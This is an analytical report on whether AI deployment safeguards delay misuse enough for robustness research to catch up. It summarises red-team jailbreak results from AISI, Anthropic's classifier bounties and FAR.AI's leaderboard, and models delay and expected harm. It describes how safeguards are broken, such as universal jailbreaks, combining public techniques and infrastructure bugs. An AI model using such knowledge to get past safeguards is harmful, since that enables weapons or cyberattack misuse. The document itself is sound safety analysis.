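# Whether deployment safeguards buy time for robustness research to catch up with capabilities

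## The argument that safeguards buy time

A safeguard is a technical measure that a developer applies to a deployed AI model to prevent misuse. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out harmful answers, monitoring conversations and banning abusive accounts. Developers now combine several of these on their most capable models, mainly to keep people from getting help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. One argument for safeguards is that they buy time by delaying serious misuse until researchers learn to build models that resist attack on their own.

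Developers need safeguards because they release models that already have dangerous knowledge and skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background used leading models to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. Their odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of a group that had only the internet. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that its newest systems pose a "substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", where uplift means whatever a model adds to what a person could do with the other tools available.

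Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model is hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes removing harmful material from training data as promising, but the datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of catching all of it. A company that sells a model for its coding ability also cannot easily withhold the coding skills that would help an attacker.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training does not reliably stop people who set out to get round it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded on a Claude model with safety training and no other protection. In *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards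 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Both figures depend on which attacks the testers chose, so neither is a real-world rate, but both are far too high for a company to rely on safety training alone.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each of which works for most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Someone planning an attack needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one answer may not help them much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the expert time this took rose from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart.

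### The layers of a deployed system

The first safeguard is refusal training, which takes place before release. In a common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. Developers also use adversarial training, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats as the basic defence against jailbreaks. They repeatedly search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. All of this training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.

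A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads inputs or outputs while someone is using a model and blocks those it judges harmful. When classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic has also developed a two-stage design that uses less compute. A lightweight probe screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate results it computes on the way to an answer) and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier, which reads the question and answer together. None of these classifiers, including the probe, changes the model's parameters.

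Log review happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Some leads come from outside the company. For its earlier protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, Anthropic set up a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and partnerships for sharing threat intelligence.

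Developers can also control who has access to a model. They can close the accounts of malicious users they catch. They can also offer a less guarded version to people they have vetted, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

Refusal training and adversarial training change the model itself. Classifiers, log review and bans operate outside it, so a developer can remove them without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues call combining these layers defence in depth. Each layer misses some harmful requests, but a request has to get past all of them to succeed. The combination protects well as long as the layers don't all miss the same requests.

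Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. The term can describe the whole guarded product or the model alone, and the two are easily confused. A product may be very hard to jailbreak even though the model inside it is easy to jailbreak on its own. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, gives this as the rationale for placing safeguards around the model, which are supposed to prevent harm "even if the core model has vulnerabilities". In the argument that safeguards buy time, robustness research means work on the model itself.

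One reason to want a robust model even with safeguards around it is that the safeguards may have gaps. AISI points out that a developer may build a monitoring model for a single category of misuse, which leaves other categories much easier to reach, and that a weak monitor can fall behind as the model it guards grows more capable. These safeguards also work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and can therefore switch the classifiers off. Robustness to jailbreaks would not fully solve that problem, because people can cheaply train the refusals out of a downloaded copy. The model would also have to resist tampering, which is harder to achieve.

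### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. Safeguards hold for a useful time against the people who would misuse the model.
2. When someone breaks a safeguard, the developer repairs it before misusers exploit the break widely.
3. Attackers have no equally capable model without safeguards to turn to.
4. Robustness research advances fast enough to use the time.
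5. Safeguards do not cost as much time as they gain.

If all five hold, a developer that guards today's models gives researchers the time to produce models that depend much less on guarding.

A safeguard's durability and the speed of its repair can partly compensate for each other. A safeguard that a skilled attacker breaks in a day may still protect the public if the developer fixes the flaw within hours, and one that is never repaired still buys the time it took to break. But the argument also assumes that misusers have no equally capable model without safeguards, and nothing can compensate if that premise is false. If they can download such a model, even the best classifier does not delay them.

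*Rapid Response* (2024) proposes quick repair as an alternative to building a static system that resists every possible jailbreak. Developers would watch for new jailbreaks and defend against each one soon after it appears. On that view, they are not waiting for robustness research to succeed. A developer that could always repair in time would have fairly little need for a robust model, so the more fully the second premise holds, the less urgent the fourth becomes.

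Only the fourth premise concerns robustness, and the record there is poor. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI pointed out that systems that play board games at a superhuman level still lose badly to adversarial attacks, although safety researchers had often expected robustness to come automatically as systems grew more capable. A more recent survey, *SoK* (2026), warns that language models may stay vulnerable if research on attacks keeps outpacing research on defences. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found attackers ahead at every model size they studied, but thought that defence could gain the advantage in the long run if the trends continued.

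As for the fifth premise, safeguards use up staff time and goodwill. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5 by moving staff from other teams. This delayed the work those people had been doing. Safeguards also block some harmless requests (false positives), including some from biologists and network defenders whose work would make misuse less damaging.

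### Who claims what

AISI makes the most direct claim that safeguards delay misuse. It concedes that they will not prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly and it becomes harder to ensure that everyone who builds one also safeguards it. But AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can "meaningfully delay" the point at which malicious uses become cheap and broadly accessible. The delay helps create an adaptation buffer, the period between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users being able to use it in practice. AISI says that during this period people can deploy beneficial applications, governments and others can strengthen governance, and society can become more resilient, but it does not list robustness research among these developments.

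The AI policy researcher Helen Toner set out the idea of the buffer at more length in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published in the spring of 2025. She starts from the same fall in costs. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later, she writes, so trying to deny a fixed capability to everyone forever would become steadily more invasive and less effective. She would use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, invest in vaccines and help the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. Toner describes two ways to lengthen it: forecasting a dangerous capability earlier and delaying its wide availability. Safeguards on a closed model can help only with the delay.

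People at AISI had been thinking along similar lines for some time. In his talk *Safeguards in 2025+* (2025), Xander Davies, speaking as head of the institute's safeguards team, said the aim was to preserve a gap between defensive and malicious use and to "give some time for society to brace for impact". He thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and more tractable to find and mitigate each one so that misusers could not keep their access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already made the case for preparing society, arguing that limits on what models can do become less feasible as smaller and smaller actors gain the means to train advanced systems, and that such limits were never failsafe.

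Anthropic's purpose is narrower. When it launched Fable 5, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible", and that its goal was to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough for it to detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Three weeks later, as it prepared to restore access it had suspended because of US export controls, Anthropic went further and said that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It compared this to ordinary software, none of which is immune to vulnerabilities. It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that were probably harmless anyway, and some narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour. It wants to work with its partners to find the major jailbreaks first and fix them.

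These statements refer to quite different time scales. AISI and Toner mean the months or years before a capability spreads, which they want society to use. Anthropic means the interval between one jailbreak and its exploitation, which it wants for its own engineers. A safeguard could succeed by Anthropic's standard, with every serious break repaired promptly, and still give society very little time if an unguarded model of equal ability appeared the next month.

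It is hard to find an author who says outright that safeguards buy time for robustness research. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI comes close. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* he noted that researchers had written some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make a model fail, without solving the problem. He then asked whether robustness improves with scale as capabilities do, and if so whether it will "get us there fast enough". This is the fourth premise, posed as a question. But Gleave is concerned there with how fast robustness improves, and he does not present safeguards as a way to buy time for it. People who write about delay mostly want it for other purposes, so the argument combines two ideas that their proponents have largely kept separate.

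A safeguard has bought time for research in one documented case. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and kept refining the classifier afterwards. Anthropic says that holding the model back until the safeguards had improved would have delayed general access by weeks or months. But the research was meant to let more harmless requests through the classifier, and it did not make the model harder to jailbreak. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists training models themselves to better resist certain attacks as a promising future direction, but it does not say that classifiers are meant to provide protection until that work succeeds.

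Anthropic's pessimism about full robustness, which Google DeepMind partly shares, also limits the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows that developers may never be able to train models that are totally robust to jailbreaks, and notes that robustness in image classification has remained largely unsolved for a decade. It also cites security researcher Nicholas Carlini's point that with text, it is unclear how anyone would even check that they had solved the problem, since searching for inputs that defeat a model is itself a very hard computation. A version of the argument that depends on a model nobody can jailbreak therefore depends on something the safeguards' developers do not expect. A more modest version is worth testing, in which models' own training makes jailbreaking them so difficult that much less depends on the classifiers around them.

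## What counts as a delay and how to calculate it

The same safeguard may hold off a novice for months and an expert for days, so each estimate of delay has to cover one capability and one class of attacker. The delay is the time between the date those attackers could have used the capability without safeguards (normally the model's release date) and the date they can use it with safeguards.

Attackers can reach a guarded capability in three ways. They can find or buy a usable jailbreak. They can go to a company that offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Or they can download an open-weight model that has caught up. The delay ends as soon as one of these becomes possible:

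delay = earliest of (usable jailbreak, weaker provider's equal model, equal open-weight model) − date of unguarded access

A jailbreak is usable if it works for long enough, and on enough requests, for the attacker to finish the task. One that the developer fixes the next day is little use to somebody who needs weeks of help. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. That threshold is reasonable for testing, but a jailbreak that meets it is not enough for an attacker whose plan depends on the requests that still fail.

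Another model can cancel the delay from a safeguard only if it is as good at the harmful task, regardless of how the models rank overall. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded universal jailbreaks for under $300 each. While those jailbreaks worked, Fable 5's stronger safeguards added almost no delay for any harmful task at which Grok or Gemini was just as good.

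Anthropic makes a similar comparison in a draft 0-to-4 scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks. One criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to the tools already available to an attacker, and a jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 overall. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that did the same today would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A delay can likewise end without the safeguard getting any weaker, once attackers can get everything it withholds from another source.

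### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer releases a guarded model in month 0. The dates below are invented.

| How attackers get the capability | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Usable jailbreak | month 3 | month 12 |
| Weaker provider's equal model | month 8 | month 8 |
| Equal open-weight model | month 5 | month 5 |
| Delay | 3 months | 5 months |

The expert gets in through a jailbreak. The novice would need a year to find one, so the open-weight model sets the novice's date.

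Suppose the developer improves the safeguards until the expert needs six months to find a jailbreak. The expert's delay rises from three months to five, because in month 5 the expert can stop looking and download the open-weight model. The novice's delay doesn't change. Making the safeguards even stronger wouldn't delay either of them any longer.

The delay can be no longer than the open-weight lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so a maximum delay of five months is plausible.

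The expert's jailbreak can also shorten the novice's delay. If the expert posts it online in month 3, in a form novices can use, the novice's delay falls to three months as well, unless the developer fixes the flaw quickly.

So far the comparison has been with an unguarded release on the same day, but without safeguards the developer might have done something else. Suppose it would have kept the model private until month 4 and then released it, giving the expert access that month. The guarded release in month 0 gave the expert access in month 3, so the delay relative to that alternative is minus one month. The right comparison depends on what the developer would have done, which outsiders seldom know.

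### Why delays do not add up

Five-month delays on ten successive models do not add up to fifty months for researchers, because each delay starts when its own capability appears. By the time a delay ends, developers have usually moved on to something more capable.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why capabilities keep spreading in this staggered way. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers reach a level that only the largest could once afford, while the largest get a better model for the same money. In their illustration, the biggest spender reaches a dangerous capability, X, first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. A second dangerous capability, Y, then spreads in the same order.

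Suppose that without safeguards attackers would get X in month 10 and Y in month 22. If safeguards delay each by five months, attackers get X in month 15 and Y in month 27, still twelve months apart. Attackers stay five months behind the frontier no matter how many well-guarded models the developer releases, and they fall further behind only if the developer lengthens the delay. If the delay shrinks to two months by the time Y appears, attackers get Y in month 24, only nine months after X.

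A constant lead can still help some defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their better models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, though they warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers too heavily for this to work. A security team can use a five-month lead afresh with every new model, whereas robustness researchers have to finish a long piece of work before a particular capability gets out.

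That deadline belongs to a fixed level of capability. Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, wherever it happens to be, from those that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. She puts bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure in the fixed group. If C is the date on which such a capability would reach attackers without safeguards, D is the delay and R is the date on which developers can train sufficiently robust models, then safeguards have bought enough time only if

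R ≤ C + D

If every capability reaches attackers D months late, the deadline for stopping any one of them moves by D months, once.

Suppose a capability would reach attackers today without safeguards, and D is five months. If the research needs another six months, it still finishes one month late, but safeguards have cut the period of exposure from six months to one, which is a large improvement. If the research needs five years, safeguards cut the exposure only from 60 months to 55, which makes very little difference.

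Safeguards that move the deadline from C to C + D change the outcome only if the research finishes after C and no later than C + D. Research finished earlier would have met the original deadline, and anything later is still too late. If the research were equally likely to finish at any time in the next five years, the chance of it finishing during a five-month delay within that period would be one in twelve.

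This test slightly underestimates the value of slow research, because each capability has its own deadline. If D is still five months, a robustness method that arrives in month 60 is too late for a capability released today but in time for one that appears in month 55 or later.

In another way, the test is too lenient, because making a closed model robust blocks only one means of access, the jailbreak. In the table above, if the developer had made its model impossible to jailbreak in month 2, the expert's delay would have risen only from three months to five, because the open-weight model would still have come out in month 5. A longer delay would require the other developers to use the method too, and the method would have to withstand tampering by people who download the model.

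### Reducing harm without delaying it

Safeguards can prevent a lot of harm without delaying experts at all. Suppose that in one year 100 novices attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and five experts attempt one, each with a 10% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 1.5, with 1 from novices and 0.5 from experts. If a safeguard makes 90 of the novices give up permanently but doesn't affect the experts, the expected number falls to 0.6, a 60% reduction.

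A safeguard can also delay every attacker without preventing any attacks. This happens if it holds everyone off for three months and then fails, and the attackers all wait and try again. The delay may still be very useful, but only if somebody uses the three months well.

The novices in the first example have to stay away even after an equally capable open-weight model appears. Some might, because they lose interest, come to the attention of the police, or never get a downloaded model working. But a developer can't assume that someone its classifier blocks today will still be inactive in six months.

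Other measures reduce harm after a capability has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides them into those that discourage or obstruct dangerous use, those that block or limit the initial harm once someone has misused the capability, and those that contain the damage that follows. None of them changes the date on which attackers get access.

A large fall in expected harm therefore isn't enough to show that safeguards give robustness research time to catch up. It may be an excellent reason to have safeguards, perhaps a better one than delay, but it gives researchers no extra time against the experts, who are most able to do serious damage.

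### From red-team hours to expected harm

Red teams, which developers pay or invite to attack their systems, can measure how many hours it takes to get past a safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn that number into an estimate of harm, since the number itself is neither a delay nor an amount of harm prevented. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says this one is meant to let developers set thresholds on measured safeguard strength and decide openly whether to release a model.

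In the example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its guarded model does not raise expected harm above some threshold, such as a number of deaths per year or an amount of financial damage. It considers attackers who are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer relies on experts to confirm that the model could push risk over the threshold only by helping novices with such attempts. If the model also gives experts a lot of help, the argument doesn't cover it.

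The calculation starts with a list of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. Red-team members try to get each request answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Bans are awkward to test with a red team, because members who keep losing their accounts can do little other testing. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells members when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

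The timing of safeguard updates also has to be adjusted for testing. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-team member with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, but experts judge that a real novice, busy with the rest of the project, would benefit from no more than three answers a day. So during testing the developer updates its safeguards after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

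The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested to estimate how much extra time a real novice would need to get a given number of requests answered. Clymer and colleagues want this estimate to be conservative, so they would hire people who are better at jailbreaking than novices, pay them a bonus for success, make sure they own no shares in the company, and give them everything a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale online.

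### The uplift model

To find out how much harm that extra time prevents, the developer uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Here are its inputs, with H standing for harm.

| Input | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | attempts per year | expert judgement |
| H | average harm from a successful attempt | expert judgement |
| f(t) | how the time novices are willing to spend varies among them | expert judgement |
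| p_none(t) | chance of success after time t without the model | expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | chance of success after time t with the unguarded model | expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Q | requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded model | expert judgement, using capability tests |
| E(r) | extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | red-team tests, extrapolated |

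Expected harm per year is

a × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across novices who persist for different lengths of time. The developer calculates expected harm twice, first with p_none, the chance of success in a world without its model, and then with p_post, the chance of success with the guarded model. The difference is the uplift the guarded model provides.

It gets p_post from the unguarded figures:

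p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

This means a novice who has had r requests answered is as likely to succeed as with the unguarded model, but has taken E(r) longer to get there. Say a novice makes three requests a day and needs 30 answers, which takes ten days with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice reaches the same point on day 30, or never reaches it if they were only willing to spend 20 days.

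Another example with invented numbers shows how to turn this into an estimate of harm. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, giving up after 20 days in half of them and after 60 days in the other half. Without the model, none of the 20-day attempts and 1% of the 60-day attempts succeed, which makes 0.5 successes a year. With the unguarded model, 2% of the 20-day attempts and 5% of the 60-day attempts succeed, which makes 3.5 successes a year.

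Now suppose the safeguards triple the time everything takes. In 60 days, a novice gets only as far as they would in 20 days with the unguarded model, so the 60-day group's chance of success is 2%. The 20-day group gets no further than day 7 of an unguarded attempt, so its chance is zero. That makes one success a year. The guarded model therefore adds 0.5 successes a year to the original 0.5, while the unguarded model added three. If the threshold is the harm from one extra success a year, the developer can release the guarded model but not the unguarded one.

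In this calculation, safeguards prevent harm by slowing each attempt, so that some people give up. The calculation does not include the date on which an equally capable model appears elsewhere. Suppose another company releases such a model with open weights, and the developer raises its estimate of what novices can do without its own model from 0.5 successes a year to 3.5. The guarded model no longer adds anything, so the developer easily meets its threshold, even though the world has become more dangerous and the delay has ended. Taken literally, the equations now give the guarded model an uplift of minus 2.5 successes a year, because they rest on the assumption that novices will keep struggling with it when an easier model is available.

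### Acting before the threshold

Clymer and colleagues add three rules to keep the estimate current and make the developer act on it. The developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, it keeps testing with a red team that can search for jailbreaks for months and buy ones that novices could afford. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

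The paper checks the one-month rule with a simulation. Novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen date a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because novices partway through an attempt still need time to finish. In the example run, risk crosses the threshold after three months, so a developer that acts within a month has two months to spare.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, or when. This is plausible only if the jailbreak stays private, since news of it could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The result also depends on attempts being slow. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and leave such fast threats as an open problem.

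### Which numbers are guesses

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three months come from a simulation with example settings. They describe the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Of the inputs in the table, only the time needed to get past the safeguards comes directly from testing them, and it is partly extrapolated. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm each success would do and the time novices are willing to spend.

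Experts don't agree closely on such quantities. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change various risk factors, then did so again after a discussion. Their estimates varied much more for the inputs that correspond to a and H (the number of attackers, the attempts each would make per year, and the impact) than for the other factors.

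Similar estimates in biology also depend heavily on assumptions about severity. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers an AI system that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan attacks. It concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the rise in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the true average were a tenth of that, the estimate would fall to 1,200 deaths a year, even though the AI's capabilities would be the same.

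*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* similarly breaks risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Their median estimates of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This was a pilot survey, and a developer using a fixed damage threshold could reach opposite decisions at the two ends of that range.

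In the invented example above, suppose there are 250 attempts a year instead of 100. The guarded model then adds 1.25 successes a year instead of 0.5, which puts it over the threshold even though the red team's results are the same. The safeguards still remove five sixths of the uplift, because the number of attempts and the harm per success scale the guarded and unguarded figures equally. A developer can therefore be more confident about the share of the added harm its safeguards prevent than about whether the remaining harm is acceptable. But even that share depends on how long novices are willing to keep trying, which red-team tests do not measure.

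## How long safeguards hold against skilled attackers

Skilled red teams have typically needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model and minutes for a poorly defended one. Most published times come from AISI, which attacks companies' models with their cooperation and tells them what it finds.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to jailbreak two leading AI systems, released six months apart, into helping with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop one like the second.

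The expert did different work in the two tests, though. On the first system they only had to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability, while on the second they had to find a new jailbreak. If the first developer had already blocked the public attack, the expert might have needed another hour or another week to find a new one. Some of the fortyfold increase may therefore come from fixing known vulnerabilities. That is worth doing, since novices can use them, but it is a smaller achievement than making new vulnerabilities forty times harder to find.

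The comparison shows that at least one company had safeguards that took an expert most of a day to break. It doesn't show that any single developer improved that much in six months, because AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that one company made both. AISI attributes the progress to companies adding layers of protection and working harder to find and fix jailbreaks. It has seen no strong evidence that greater capability alone makes models harder to jailbreak.

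### Differences between domains and companies

The seven-hour figure applies to biology, one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's results, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times also varied between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

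Companies have devoted more resources to safeguards against biological misuse, but this misuse may also be easier to block. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a developer can block a category with few harmless uses without obstructing many legitimate users. That is harder in cybersecurity, where defenders look for the same vulnerabilities as attackers. Safeguards can have gaps even within one category. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

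Test results that OpenAI published in July 2026 for its GPT-5.6 models show a similar gap. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases.

OpenAI argues that a single safeguard failure matters less in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It therefore focuses on blocking universal jailbreaks.

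AISI has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking help. OpenAI reported in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that AISI had developed one in six hours of expert red-teaming. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. In May, The Indian Express carried a New York Times article that also put the time needed to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at about six hours, probably referring to the same test.

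By the spring of 2026, an expert needed about as long to break one company's cyber safeguards as to break the stronger of the two biological safeguards in AISI's earlier comparison. That is a big improvement on 10 minutes, but still less than a working day.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has reported a much better result, with red-teamers spending more than 1,700 hours on one of its Constitutional Classifiers systems without finding a universal jailbreak. These systems are named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples for training the classifiers. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons agents.

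The first version of the classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. Participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against it. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic developed a stronger and cheaper replacement. They compared four designs:

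- The 2025 design has one classifier for what the user writes and another for what the model writes.
- The exchange classifier reads both sides of the conversation together.
- The two-stage design puts a cheaper classifier in front, so that the expensive one checks only suspicious exchanges.
- The final design replaces the cheaper classifier with an activation probe, then combines the probe's score with a classifier's for the second check.

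The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers overlap more in what they miss.

To test the designs, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each answer scored points for including key details from a list, and it passed if it scored at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if more than five of its eight answers passed.

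| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Jailbreaks passing on all eight questions | Computing cost, relative to 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage design | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 28% |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5% |

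The four complete jailbreaks of the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the final design. One of them found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, but nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

The final design is also far cheaper. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computing costs, and it flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, so a company can afford to run a safeguard like this on every query.

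Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues mention an earlier definition under which a jailbreak is universal if it works consistently on a majority of the target questions. The high-risk vulnerability in the final design passed on at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to qualify. It would also meet FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters if it passed on seven or more.

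The final design's cost savings are much more certain than its gain in robustness, because its lower vulnerability rate could easily be luck. If it were only as strong as the two-stage design, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and about half of such tests would find one or none. If it were only as strong as the 2025 design, the average would be 3.7, and about 12% of tests would find one or none. These figures assume that red-teamers find vulnerabilities independently and at a steady rate. So there is some evidence that the final design is more robust than the 2025 one, but very little that it is more robust than the two-stage design.

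Anthropic made the test harder for the last two designs to pass by raising the top reward and giving participants sample questions with the marking schemes. Even if the final design's vulnerability rate only equalled that of the designs tested before these changes, that would suggest some improvement.

Experts may find a universal jailbreak even when bounty participants do not. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage design found no universal jailbreak that passed on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same design, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the month after Anthropic published its results, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

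A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks during development, and that a configuration error would make even a perfect classifier useless. Testing the classifier on its own would miss these failures.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The results of these tests are hard to compare because each test used its own rules. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, tested four companies' models on the same set of attacks. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

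FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 among the random attacks and 385 among the expert-guided ones, at a cost of about $58 each. It found 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 random and 231 expert-guided), at about $278 each. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a minimum cost for finding one, $14,200.

These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone starting from nothing would have to build their own tools, although they might also be able to copy a jailbreak for free. The ratios between the costs are more informative than the amounts. Finding a universal jailbreak costs at least 50 times as much on the two strong models as on Gemini, and more than 240 times as much as on Grok.

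The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would hardly delay a skilled attacker, so the first premise of the argument fails almost completely for these models. All the weaknesses FAR.AI found were to known classes of attack that other developers already defend against, and random combinations of public techniques were enough to exploit some of them.

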